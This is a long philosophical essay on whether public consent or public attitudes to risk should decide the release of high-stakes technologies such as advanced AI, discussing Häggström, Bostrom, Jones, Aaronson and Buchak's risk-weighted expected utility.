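# Should Public Consent or Public Attitudes to Risk Decide Whether a High-Stakes Technology Is Released?

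## Risk imposed on others, and three ways to justify it

New technologies can harm people who never chose to use them. A dam, a nuclear reactor or an advanced AI system exposes its neighbours, and sometimes everyone alive, to some chance of harm, while a small group of developers or officials decides whether to go ahead. Philosophers call this risk imposition, whether or not the harm occurs. Those who defend imposing a risk commonly argue that the expected benefits exceed the expected harms. Critics answer that the people exposed should have a say, either by giving or refusing consent or through a decision that follows their own attitudes to risk.

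In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström (2025) illustrates the problem with a taxi ride. A passenger is riding with two close family members when the bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver wants to jump the gap and asks the passengers first. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of causing a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström takes it for granted that the passengers refuse.

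Häggström wrote this in August 2025, just before OpenAI released its GPT-5 model, and compared the driver with Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. The cases differ in three ways. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability that a new AI model will cause a catastrophe. The stakes are far larger on both sides, with a useful product for many millions of customers weighed against about eight billion lives. Altman, unlike the driver, had asked few or none of the people at risk for permission. Häggström thinks all three differences mean Altman should show more restraint than the driver. The larger stakes are a less clear reason for restraint, because the possible good grows along with the possible harm, and much of the dispute over AI is about how the two compare.

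Häggström finds a precedent in the Trinity test, the first detonation of an atomic bomb, in New Mexico in July 1945. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the bomb, had considered whether the heat might set off a fusion reaction in the air and ignite the atmosphere. Their calculations strongly indicated that it would not. According to the summary quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the heated air would always lose more energy to radiation than the reactions produced. The three physicists who wrote up the argument still called further work "highly desirable", because the reasoning was complex and had little experimental support.

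The report that records this doubt dates from 1946, a year after the test, although Häggström places it before. It is uncertain how closely the report follows the wartime calculations. His point largely stands, because a gap that physicists still saw in 1946 was presumably there in 1945, and the test went ahead. Nobody asked the public, who did not know that the bomb existed.

### When a risk is imposed

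The atmosphere did not ignite, and later work showed that it could not have. By the definition above, the physicists still imposed a risk, given what they knew. Philosophers disagree about what could be wrong with imposing a "pure" risk, one that never turns into harm. A popular answer is that being at risk is itself a harm. *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm* (2021) examines this answer, calling it the Harm View.

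Saner's account of imposed risk in *Imposed Risk Controversies* (1982) excludes natural hazards, dangers that people create for themselves, and dangers that arise from a prior agreement, such as the risks an employee meets at work or a customer takes on with a product. He also argues that someone who moves next to an existing factory has accepted its risks, but someone who already lives there when the factory arrives has not, even if its arrival was predictable. Otherwise, anyone could threaten to start a dangerous activity and demand payment to refrain. If the same reasoning carries over to AI, a paying subscriber has accepted some of the risks of a model, but a person who has never used one has accepted none, even after years of warning.

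### One gamble, two reasonable choices

The usual standard for choices under risk is expected utility, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For two outcomes with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ and values *u*₁ and *u*₂, it is *p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂. Expected deaths are calculated the same way. If a release had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths. Häggström does this calculation and gives it serious weight, but he does not treat it as decisive, because theorists still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

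Two people can agree on every number in such a calculation and still choose differently. The philosopher Johanna Thoma gives a medical example in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022). One treatment is certain to shorten the patient's life by two years. The other has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise doesn't shorten it at all. The second treatment's expected loss is 0.1 × 18 = 1.8 years, so a patient who minimizes expected loss will choose it. A more cautious patient, who accepts the same 10% and values every year of life equally, may prefer the certain loss of two years in order to rule out losing 18. Thoma finds both choices intuitively rational, and a growing number of decision theorists agree.

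These patients differ in their risk attitude, which is how much weight a person gives to worse outcomes relative to better ones when the probabilities and values of the outcomes are held fixed. The cautious patient is risk-avoidant, meaning that worse outcomes get more weight than their probability alone would give them. If this patient believes the chance of the 18-year loss is 10% but gives it a weight of 12%, it counts as a loss of 2.16 years, and the certain loss of two years becomes the better option. The philosopher Lara Buchak has built this kind of weighting into a decision rule called risk-weighted expected utility (REU).

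A choice does not by itself reveal a risk attitude. Buchak, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), describes two coffee drinkers who would both rather have one cup for certain than a coin flip between none and two. One cannot tolerate more than one cup, so a second is worth nothing. The other would enjoy both cups equally but wants a guaranteed minimum. Standard expected utility theory can only describe both drinkers as getting less value from each additional cup. Some theorists accept this, and others hold that a rational person should not be cautious about value itself. Any proposal to measure risk attitudes separately from what people value therefore relies on a contested distinction.

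### Benefit, consent and risk attitudes

One way for a developer or government to defend releasing a risky technology is to make an expected-benefit case: the benefits, weighted by their probabilities, exceed the harms, weighted the same way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes such a case for AI that far surpasses human abilities in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares developing superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, who is also at risk without the operation. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence might prevent many of these deaths.

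Another defence is that the people affected agreed. Individual consent is informed, voluntary permission from each of them. Any of them may refuse, so requiring it for a technology that reaches everyone would give every person on Earth a veto. Collective consent is permission given for a group by a recognised procedure, such as a vote, and it binds those who disagree. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, asks for consent from a solid majority of the world's population and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. An October 2025 statement, announced in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is both a broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in".

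The remaining defence is that those affected would take the gamble themselves, given how they weigh bad outcomes against good ones. Bostrom's surgery analogy allows for this defence, since he lists the patient's tolerance for risk among the factors that matter to the decision. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the patient's preferences nevertheless play no part in the analysis, and that a utilitarian planner in effect schedules the surgery. This is somewhat unfair, because some of Bostrom's models give each additional year of life less value than the one before, which makes gambling for a much longer life less attractive. But he assumes how quickly that value declines instead of basing it on what people say they prefer.

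Consent and risk attitudes are different, though easily confused. Consent is something a person does, whereas a risk attitude is a fact about a person. A researcher can try to estimate that attitude from survey answers or past behaviour without the person ever learning what the estimate is for. Saner insists that even if someone would voluntarily run a risk in exchange for some benefit, it does not follow that others may impose the risk and deliver the benefit.

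In the taxi case, all of these considerations count against the jump. For a passenger with 40 years left to live, a 1% chance of death reduces life expectancy by almost five months, while the jump saves five minutes. No one with an ordinary attitude to risk would favor it, and the passengers say no. The case is persuasive partly because the considerations agree, but it cannot show which should prevail when they conflict.

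They can easily conflict. Suppose a health authority must choose one of Thoma's treatments for a whole region. The gamble gives each patient 0.2 more years in expectation, but if most patients are risk-avoidant, their attitudes favour the certain loss. A referendum could go either way. Cautious patients might vote for the gamble because they trust the authority's doctors, and bolder ones might vote against it because they resent how the authority handled the matter.

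Large accidents produce a similar conflict. Sven Ove Hansson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), compares a 1-in-1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1-in-100,000 chance that fifty people die. The first risk has twice the expected deaths (0.001 against 0.0005), so someone who maximizes expected utility and counts all deaths equally cannot prefer it. Someone especially averse to large disasters might still prefer the first, and Hansson thinks this kind of caution is common and seems morally reasonable.

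### Why people oppose a release

Someone who opposes a release may think the danger is greater than the developer believes, value the outcomes differently, or be more averse to risk. A "no" in an opinion poll could reflect any of these reasons or a mixture of them.

Estimates of danger are beliefs, so Hansson distinguishes pessimism, which concerns what a person expects, from cautiousness, which concerns how a person chooses. Beliefs can change quickly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a talk and discussion at Harvard University. The median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI, if developed unimpeded, rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards, with the largest shifts among people who knew least about the subject. People who attend such an event are hardly representative of the public, but their opposition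 to AI could have grown in one evening without any change in their values or their caution.

Differences in what people value are harder to notice when calculating expected benefit, because the person calculating has already chosen what to count. Bostrom counts the length and quality of existing people's lives. The LessWrong commenter pointed out that ordinary people also want their children to be happy and want to live in a world they understand. Häggström adds that he cares about future generations, whom Bostrom's analysis sets aside.

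Häggström also guesses how the average person would respond if asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects incredulity, even at 1%. He has no survey to support this, and even if he is right, the reaction would not necessarily reflect an attitude to risk. It would if the person wants the extra years but refuses to gamble for them. But they may not much want a thousand years of life, or may care more about what happens to everyone else. Disagreement about the actual danger cannot explain the reaction, because the question is about which probability would be acceptable.

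Existing surveys partly separate the sources. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public support for military AI in nine countries, uses one set of four questions for the perceived benefits of AI and another for its perceived risks, because a respondent may consider AI both highly beneficial and highly risky. This is more informative than asking whether people like AI. But a high score for perceived risk could mean that the respondent thinks harm is likely or that it would be terrible, and neither set measures how the respondent would choose between gambles.

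What a developer can reasonably say to opponents depends on why they object. Better evidence about safety may satisfy someone who overestimated the danger. It does not address the objections of someone who accepts the developer's probabilities but dislikes the future the technology would bring, or someone who finds the gamble unacceptable at those probabilities. People may also object simply because nobody asked them, a complaint about consent that would remain even if they liked the gamble.

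### Deciding, setting limits and advising

People who want public views to count disagree about what role those views should play. Häggström's demand for collective consent gives them the strongest role, in which the public decides. He has in mind democratic elections in which campaigns centre on AI risk and voters are well informed about it, and he observed in 2025 that none of this was in place. A "no" in such a vote counts the same whether it comes from a mistaken estimate of the danger or from a settled aversion to taking risks.

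Public views could instead set limits within which developers and officials are free to decide. The limit would naturally be an acceptable-risk threshold, a probability of a stated harm above which a release is not allowed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of human extinction they would accept in return for continued AI development, and put his own at 2%. As Häggström describes it, Aaronson's figure reflects his hope that AI will protect humanity from other dangers, so it depends on his beliefs and values as well as his attitude to risk. Häggström also warns against applying such a number to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% chance of extinction, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be just under a half.

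A risk threshold can be set without relying on public attitudes. Saner wants limits that do not vary with anyone's values, and derives them from what he thinks respect for persons requires. Under his proposal, a person exposed to an annual risk of serious injury of about 1 in 100,000 or more could have it stopped. At around 1 in a million the parties should compromise, and at 1 in 10 million or less there would be no legal remedy. If public attitudes set the limits, these numbers could change with surveys or votes.

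The public's weakest role is to advise. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) is a public opinion study of AI tools for legal consultation and dispute mediation, intended to guide the management of AI risks. The European Union's AI Act already classifies mediation as high-risk and consultation as not, but little was known about which risks and benefits the public sees in either, or how people weigh them against each other. Regulators can choose whether to act on such findings. Unlike officials counting votes, they can also examine the reasons behind people's answers and give less weight to a fear based on a factual mistake than to one that remains after people learn the facts.

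## How expected-benefit arguments for release work

A regulator who consults the public still needs some way to compare a technology's benefits with its dangers. Expected-benefit arguments measure both in the same unit. For advanced AI, the benefits might include much faster economic growth and much longer lives, and the danger is human extinction. Results from recent models of this tradeoff range from never switching the AI on to going ahead even if extinction is very likely. Much of that range comes from assumptions about what people value.

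### Trading extinction risk for growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how long a society should use an AI that makes everyone richer but might end humanity. In each year of use, consumption per person grows at a rate *g* and humanity faces a constant risk δ of extinction. After *T* years, consumption has risen from *c*₀ to *c*₀ × exp(*gT*), and the probability that humanity has survived is exp(−δ*T*). To simplify the mathematics, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk come at once, after which any survivors keep the same consumption forever. A planner picks the *T* with the highest expected utility, counting extinction as zero utility.

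Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as the extra growth is worth more than the expected loss of life. Suppose a year of life is worth *v* times a year's consumption. In years of consumption, the expected loss from a risk of δ is δ × *v* and the gain from growth is *g*, so the planner should stop when *v* = *g*/δ. As people get richer, they value a year of life more relative to a year's consumption, so *v* rises while the AI runs and eventually reaches that level.

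Jones puts *v* at about six for the United States today. Economists commonly value the life of a 40-year-old American at around $10 million. Spread over 40 remaining years, that is $250,000 a year, roughly six times the average consumption of $40,000. Jones then supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, five times the historical American rate, but carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. The ratio *g*/δ is 10, so the planner runs the AI until *v* has risen from six to ten.

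How long that takes depends on γ (gamma), which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of their next dollar to a half if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3. When γ is 1, which economists call log utility, doubling consumption adds the same amount to well-being however rich someone already is. In these models γ also measures aversion to gambling with consumption, because the faster extra consumption loses its value, the more a loss outweighs an equal gain.

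Under log utility (γ = 1), *v* reaches ten only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years. The chance of extinction over those years is 1 − exp(−0.4), or about one in three. With γ = 2, consumption has to rise by only 57%, and the planner stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%. With γ = 3, the planner stops after a little over two years, at a total risk of about 2%. If the AI is twice as dangerous, with a 2% risk each year, *g*/δ falls to five. Since *v* already exceeds that, at six, the planner never switches the AI on under any of the three values of γ.

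A safer AI does not always mean a lower total risk. If the annual risk in the same equations is 0.5%, the planner with log utility runs the AI for 140 years, by which time the chance of extinction is about 50%. With γ = 2, the total chance is about 5%. Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up" and offers the model as a way to see which assumptions matter. These results suggest that γ matters about as much as the annual risk.

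### Infinite wealth and longer lives

The planner is cautious when γ is 2 or more because utility then has a ceiling. If today's average American consumption is set to 1, the utility function for γ = 2 is 7 − 1/*c*. Utility today is 6, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7, a gain of one sixth, whereas extinction would reduce it to zero. Log utility has no ceiling, so a large enough increase in consumption can outweigh almost any danger.

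Jones tests this with a second model, in which society switches the AI on once and faces a single, immediate chance of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. A successful AI brings either 10% growth or a "singularity", an immediate jump to infinite consumption. In some versions it also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy to 200. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking in each case.

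| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Infinite consumption, lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

A move from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of up to one in seven, about 14%, if the alternative were no growth at all. But once the model discounts later years, ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway, which halves the limit to 7.1%.

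With log utility (γ = 1), any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists mostly use values of γ above 1. It is sensible to reject an assumption for this reason, but doing so means that a judgement about acceptable risk has helped to choose the model that is meant to determine how much risk is acceptable.

Longer lives raise the limits so much because the ceiling does not apply to them. In this model, a second century of life is as good as the first apart from discounting, whereas a third car adds less to a person's well-being than the first. Jones describes mortality and extinction as "in the same units", since each is a chance of dying. With no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50%. Discounting makes the later years count for less, which lowers the limit to between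 25% and 30% for the higher values of γ.

If AI only makes people richer, more concern for the future makes the planner more careful. The whole future is at stake, so the limit on acceptable risk falls towards zero as discounting disappears. If AI also lengthens lives, more concern for the future makes the planner accept more risk, because future generations would enjoy the longer lives too. Jones gets limits above 90% with a low discount rate, even when γ is 3.

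These high figures depend on treating a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Either way, a single person has a 10% chance of dying. Jones acknowledges that many people see extinction as worse, which would lower the limits. Growiec and Prettner's *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) offers one reason to agree with them. People can partly insure against their own deaths by having children they care about, but nothing similar protects anyone against extinction.

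### Counting years of life

Bostrom gets still higher numbers because he counts only people alive now and, in his simplest model, measures everything in years of life. He assumes the average person has 40 years left. He supposes superintelligence could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, around 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live about 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007).

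If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability *x*, expected remaining life is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. This exceeds the 40 years people would otherwise have as long as *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At exactly 97%, people exchange 40 years for a 3% chance of 1,400, which is worth 42 years in expectation. The limit is this high almost entirely because the assumed gain in lifespan is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%, though it would rise to about 67% if life also became twice as good.

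The 97% figure is the risk at which launching stops increasing life expectancy. Bostrom does not present it as an acceptable risk, and he writes that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. In an online discussion of the paper, he also said that he would not defend the exclusive focus on existing people as the correct view, only as one possible part of a more plausible one.

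Häggström regards such disclaimers as a way to escape responsibility, since Bostrom chose to publish this analysis and leave future generations for later work. Critics on the forum also objected that the paper often states its conclusions flatly instead of as consequences of an assumption. Bostrom pointed out that the subtitle refers to "existing people". But the critics are right about the wording, because the abstract opens by stating the surgery analogy as fact, before mentioning whose interests the paper considers.

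A more serious difficulty arises from a footnote in which Bostrom says that *x* could more generally stand for the expected share of the population that dies. One reader noticed that the same formula would then justify killing 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. If nobody knows in advance who will survive, each person's prospects are the same as under a 97% chance that everyone dies. Anyone who would refuse to kill the 97% must therefore care about something besides individual life expectancy.

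### Waiting for a safer launch

Most of Bostrom's paper is about when to launch, since launching now and never launching are not the only options. Waiting gives safety researchers time to reduce the danger, but people keep dying of ordinary causes in the meantime. The best time to launch is when the added safety from waiting another year no longer makes up for the deaths during that year.

Under his formula, the best launch date depends on the initial risk and how fast safety research reduces it. If the risk starts at 20% and research cuts it by a tenth each year, the best plan is to wait about eight months, until the risk falls to 19%. If it starts at 50%, the best wait is a little over nine years, again until the risk falls to 19%. But if research cuts the risk by only a hundredth each year, even a 50% risk doesn't justify a delay, because waiting achieves so little. Very fast progress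 also favours an early launch, since the risk soon becomes small.

Discounting the future makes this planner wait longer, because the centuries of life that might be gained count for less than the decades people already expect to live. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the eight-month wait becomes more than two and a half years, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to 15%. The effect can reverse if life after superintelligence would be much better than life today, since delay then postpones the improvement.

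Bostrom also uses γ, here for the declining value of extra quality-adjusted years of life rather than of extra consumption. His main value, 0.26, comes from studies in health economics. This value lengthens the waits somewhat, and he concludes that even substantial risk aversion does not change his overall findings.

But 0.26 is a mild degree of caution. Bostrom himself observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them immediately. Someone with γ = 0.26 would also refuse, but would accept if the chance of death were below 40%, ignoring discounting. An appendix covers higher and lower values of γ.

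The more elaborate models distinguish the time before anyone can build such an AI from a pause afterwards. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly. He therefore often finds it best to develop the AI quickly and then hold it back for a few months or years. If tests can show how dangerous the system is, the launch date should depend on their results, though he adds that testing is useful only if decision-makers will act on those results.

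### The patient's decision

Bostrom's surgery analogy fits these timing models well. In it, a heart patient can expect to live several more months without an operation. Waiting could bring a more skilful surgeon, but the patient's heart might fail first.

In ordinary medicine, the patient chooses whether to have the operation, so Häggström and people on the forum complain that the paper leaves out the patient's preferences and consent. Häggström anticipates the defence that people are confused about what they want, and that their true preferences are closer to Bostrom's calculation than to what they would say. He calls this paternalism. He does not reject all paternalism, but he rejects a kind that offers people very long lives at a 95% risk of killing everyone.

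Bostrom replied to the forum critics that the patient presumably does make the final decision, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform it. He thought we can work out what a choice would mean for people's interests without settling who ought to make it. He also thought the real outcome would likely come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate. The practical question would then be how different people might want to influence those processes.

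This is a good defence of doing the calculation, since a doctor can tell a patient the odds of an operation without performing it. It is a weaker defence of the analogy, because a surgeon can operate only on patients who agree, while launching superintelligence would expose everyone to the risk, including people who had refused.

The critics also argued that the calculation leaves out much of what people want. Bostrom agreed that concern for their children favours a later launch, but replied that concern for their parents favours an earlier one. Some people want to live in a world they understand. He suggested that AI could explain it better, and noted that most people already don't understand most of the technology they use. He conceded that the wish for humanity to survive needs a separate analysis, which he had set aside. That is a large concession, since many people who oppose the gamble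 presumably do so for this reason.

Another complaint was that medical research could slow ageing without superintelligence. One critic wanted the paper to estimate how likely this is. Bostrom considers a sharp fall in ordinary mortality and finds that it can make a much longer wait worthwhile for people who do not discount the future heavily, but he does not estimate how likely such a fall is.

### One gamble or many

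A simpler approach is to state the largest risk one would take. Scott Aaronson does this in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* with his Faust parameter, which he defines a little differently from Häggström, as the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He says his own "might be as high as 0.02".

Some readers mistook this 2%, the risk Aaronson would tolerate, for a forecast. He did then estimate, also at about 2%, the chance that the race to build generative AI will play a central part in human extinction. He was not entirely serious about the precision of that estimate. In *On being wrong about AI*, he jokes that he took the geometric mean of 50%, which his friends who worry most about AI might consider sane, and 0.1%, which his other friends might.

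His definition specifies a benefit, and a tolerance for risk means little without one. Someone who would accept a 2% risk to learn the deepest truths about the universe might not accept it for a slightly better chatbot. This strengthens Häggström's objection to applying the 2% figure to each new model in turn. Over 35 independent releases, that would leave about a 49% chance of survival (0.98³⁵). To keep the total risk at 2%, each release could carry a risk of at most about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

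The releases might not be independent. Perhaps all models of a certain kind are safe or none are, in which case surviving the first release would be good evidence that the rest are safe, and the total risk would stay closer to 2%. But each generation is usually more capable than the last, and past survival is weaker evidence about a system that can do new things. Häggström's arithmetic is best read as a warning that a risk limit has to cover a whole programme of development. Nor can a developer reuse the limits in Jones's second model and Bostrom's go/no-go model for the next release, because both models assume that a single gamble secures the entire benefit.

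### The danger of standing still

In Jones's models, a society that refuses AI faces no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner object to this assumption in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025). If any dangerous technology already exists, further progress can lower the risk, either by supplying solutions or by making society rich enough to spend more on safety. They conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may well be high.

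An earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), explains this with a model in which the annual chance of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. If progress stops, the annual chance stays the same and the cumulative risk keeps growing. A world with a constant risk of 0.1% a year would have about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and almost no chance of lasting 10,000. Long-term survival is possible only if the annual risk eventually falls towards zero. If more advanced technology would lower it, then doubling the pace of progress halves the time humanity spends in the dangerous period. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that even a return to 1924 would not provide safety, because people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs again.

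This is an argument against permanently halting all technology, which is much more than most critics of AI releases want. It also assumes that all technologies speed up or slow down together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the danger depends on one technology and on safety measures that improve at their own pace. Speeding up only the technology can turn a good chance of survival into certain catastrophe. Someone who wants to delay a powerful AI while safety work continues can therefore cite the same paper.

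The danger may also come from developing a technology rather than from having it. The later version, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), accepts that permanent stagnation can reduce this kind of risk, because society never carries out the most advanced experiments. Running the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk unless running many at once makes each more dangerous, in which case faster growth is riskier. Even then, the safest growth rate is above zero if existing technology poses any danger. An expected-benefit argument therefore needs a probability of disaster for refusing release as well as for releasing. These models also assume, but do not show, that deaths a release would have prevented count morally as much as deaths it causes.

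### Whose numbers

These models depend on assumptions about how people value wealth, safety and years of life, taken from economic convention or earlier studies. They also need a way to represent caution. The usual method is a curved utility function, but a person may also weight bad outcomes by more than their probability, as in Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility (REU).

People who have the same beliefs about AI and the same γ can still disagree about whether to use it, because they consume different amounts. In Jones's first model with γ = 2, an American with average consumption would want to use the AI for a while at an extinction risk of 1% a year. Someone who consumes twice as much would refuse, because their *v* is 13 instead of six, which is above the limit of ten. At 2% a year the average American would refuse too, but someone who consumes half as much has a *v* of 2.5 and would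 accept. Jones makes the general point that people with low incomes have more reason to gamble on much higher living standards.

Bostrom says an earlier launch is also in the interest of the old and the sick, who have less to lose and less time to wait. He warns that what people say they want may differ from their interests as he measures them. They may disagree with him about the danger, or an old man may prefer a later launch for the sake of a grandchild.

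Guessing these preferences for other people is risky. When Häggström guessed that most people would scoff at even a 1% risk, one of his readers replied that they would certainly accept 1% and would think seriously about 20%. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. The people who would have made decisions for these patients underestimated this reluctance.

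Jones's value of six for a year of life is for the United States. Most people a dangerous AI would put at risk live on much less than $40,000 a year and, by his reasoning, would accept a greater chance of extinction in return for growth. A planner who applies the American figure to everyone denies poorer people a gamble they might want, but using the poorer people's figure would impose that gamble on Americans who would refuse it.

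## The principle of choosing by other people's attitudes to risk

A planner might want the decision to release a technology to reflect the caution of the people exposed to it, rather than a conventional value of γ. The planner would then need a way to describe other people's attitudes to risk and a reason to follow them. Buchak describes these attitudes with risk-weighted expected utility (REU) and offers a separate moral principle for when to choose by them.

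### How the risk function works

To calculate the REU of a gamble, list its outcomes from worst to best, with utilities *u*₁ to *u*ₙ and probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ. Then:

REU = *u*₁ + *r*(*p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) × (*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(*p*₃ + … + *p*ₙ) × (*u*₃ − *u*₂) + … + *r*(*p*ₙ) × (*u*ₙ − *u*ₙ₋₁)

The chooser is certain to get at least *u*₁, so it counts in full. Each later term multiplies the improvement from one outcome to the next by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of getting at least the better outcome and *r* is the person's risk function. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², uncertain improvements get less weight than their probability, and the person is risk-avoidant. If *r*(*p*) = √*p*, they get more weight than their probability, and the person is risk-inclined.

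Suppose someone with *r*(*p*) = *p*² must choose between a certain 85 and a gamble with a 90% chance of 100 and a 10% chance of 0. These numbers are utilities, so they already reflect how much the person values each outcome. The gamble's expected utility is 0.9 × 100 = 90, which is higher than 85. But its REU is 0 + 0.9² × 100 = 81, so this person takes the certain 85. They accept that the chance of getting nothing is 10%, but give it a weight of 19% (1 − 0.81). With the same *r*, the patient in Thoma's example would count a 10% chance of losing 18 years as a loss of 3.4 years, and so would rather lose two years for certain.

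Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, applies the formula to a gamble with more outcomes. Someone with a dull, secure job of utility 4 is considering joining a start-up. It has a 20% chance of failing (utility 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of great success (6) and a 1% chance of spectacular success (7). Its expected utility is 4.01, slightly more than that of the current job. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the REU of joining is 1 + 0.8² × 3 + 0.3² × 2 + 0.01² × 1, or 3.1, so the person keeps the current job. Someone with *r*(*p*) = √*p* values the start-up at 4.9 and joins it.

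The same *r* can apply to a decision about launching a dangerous AI. The numbers here are an illustration, not an estimate of anyone's attitude. In the earlier example, a launch would either extend a person's remaining life from 40 years to 60 or kill them at once, and maximizing expected years put the limit at about a 33% chance of death. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², a launch with a chance of death *x* is worth (1 − *x*)² × 60 years, which exceeds 40 only if *x* is below about 18%.

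This attitude makes less difference when the possible gain is enormous. If success brings the 1,400 years Bostrom supposes, the limit falls only from 97% to 83%. The attitude also has a modest effect on small risks. Squaring the chance of survival roughly doubles the weight of a small chance of death, so 1% counts as about 2%. The person will accept that risk if the benefits are worth a little more than twice the expected loss.

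### Buchak's rule

Buchak asks what to do for an acquaintance with a sore shoulder, who is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would ease a pulled muscle a little but do nothing for the moderate pain of a spasm. People can reasonably choose either for themselves. For an acquaintance whose attitude to risk is unknown, Buchak thinks ice is the right choice, even if the helper would use heat on their own shoulder. Someone who used heat would deserve criticism even if it worked, and even if the acquaintance would have chosen it. Heat would be the right choice only if a pulled muscle were very unlikely.

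She generalizes from such cases to what she calls the Risk Principle, which governs decisions made for an individual. If the decision-maker knows the individual's attitude to risk, they should choose by it. If not, they should assume that the individual has "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason".

This default is specific to risk. Someone buying ice cream for a friend without knowing whether the friend likes chocolate or vanilla can pick either, and even a slight majority preference for chocolate among other people is reason enough to choose it. But Buchak thinks that if a sizeable minority would refuse a gamble, learning that most people would take it should not sway the decision-maker.

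Buchak does not settle whether the rule requires the decision-maker to know the person's attitude to risk in general or only for the choice at hand, or whether to follow an unreasonable attitude. She also leaves open whether knowing that someone would take a risk justifies taking it for them, or whether they have to consent. This last question matters for a public release because a survey cannot supply consent.

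### Why caution is the default

Buchak defends the default by considering how a decision-maker could justify a choice afterwards to the person it affected. Whenever another choice would have turned out better, that person can ask why the decision-maker did not make it. If ice has left him with a moderately painful spasm, the helper can answer well by saying that heat might have caused agony. But if heat has left him in agony, the helper can say only that ice would have been a waste if he had had a spasm, which sounds irresponsible. Buchak concludes that worse outcomes need a stronger justification and so should get extra weight when the choice is made.

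A good outcome still needs some justification if a better one was possible, so she rejects maximin, the rule of considering only the worst outcome. A helper who knows the person's own attitude to risk can also justify every outcome by saying that the gamble was worth it to the person.

Thoma complains that the 2017 paper does not elaborate on what justifies this asymmetry, which is a little harsh given the argument above. But that argument assumes that we owe a stronger justification to someone who ends up worse off, and a person who wanted bad outcomes to count only in proportion to their probability would deny that. Thoma also considers Buchak's later defence, which treats a risky choice as a question of fairness among a person's possible future selves. If fairness to the unluckiest self requires caution, it is unclear why learning that the person likes risk should change that.

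Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, concedes that she does not know why the asymmetry exists, and relies on how people judge particular cases. In one case, a carpool driver who discovers broken seat belts needs her passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to fix the belts first and arrive late, even if it turns out that all of them would have preferred to ride without belts. Most people would probably agree, but the example concerns permission, so it supports requiring consent at least as well as it supports requiring caution.

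### HIV trials and climate policy

The two halves of the rule can conflict. Early trials of possible HIV cures may offer participants a poor balance of medical risk and benefit. Buchak (2016) argues in *Why high-risk, non-expected-utility-maximizing gambles can be rational and beneficial* that researchers should not turn volunteers away for this reason alone. A volunteer may have overestimated the chance of a cure, which would be worrying. But he may also value the contribution to science, or care more about the small chance of a very good result than about the larger chance of a bad one.

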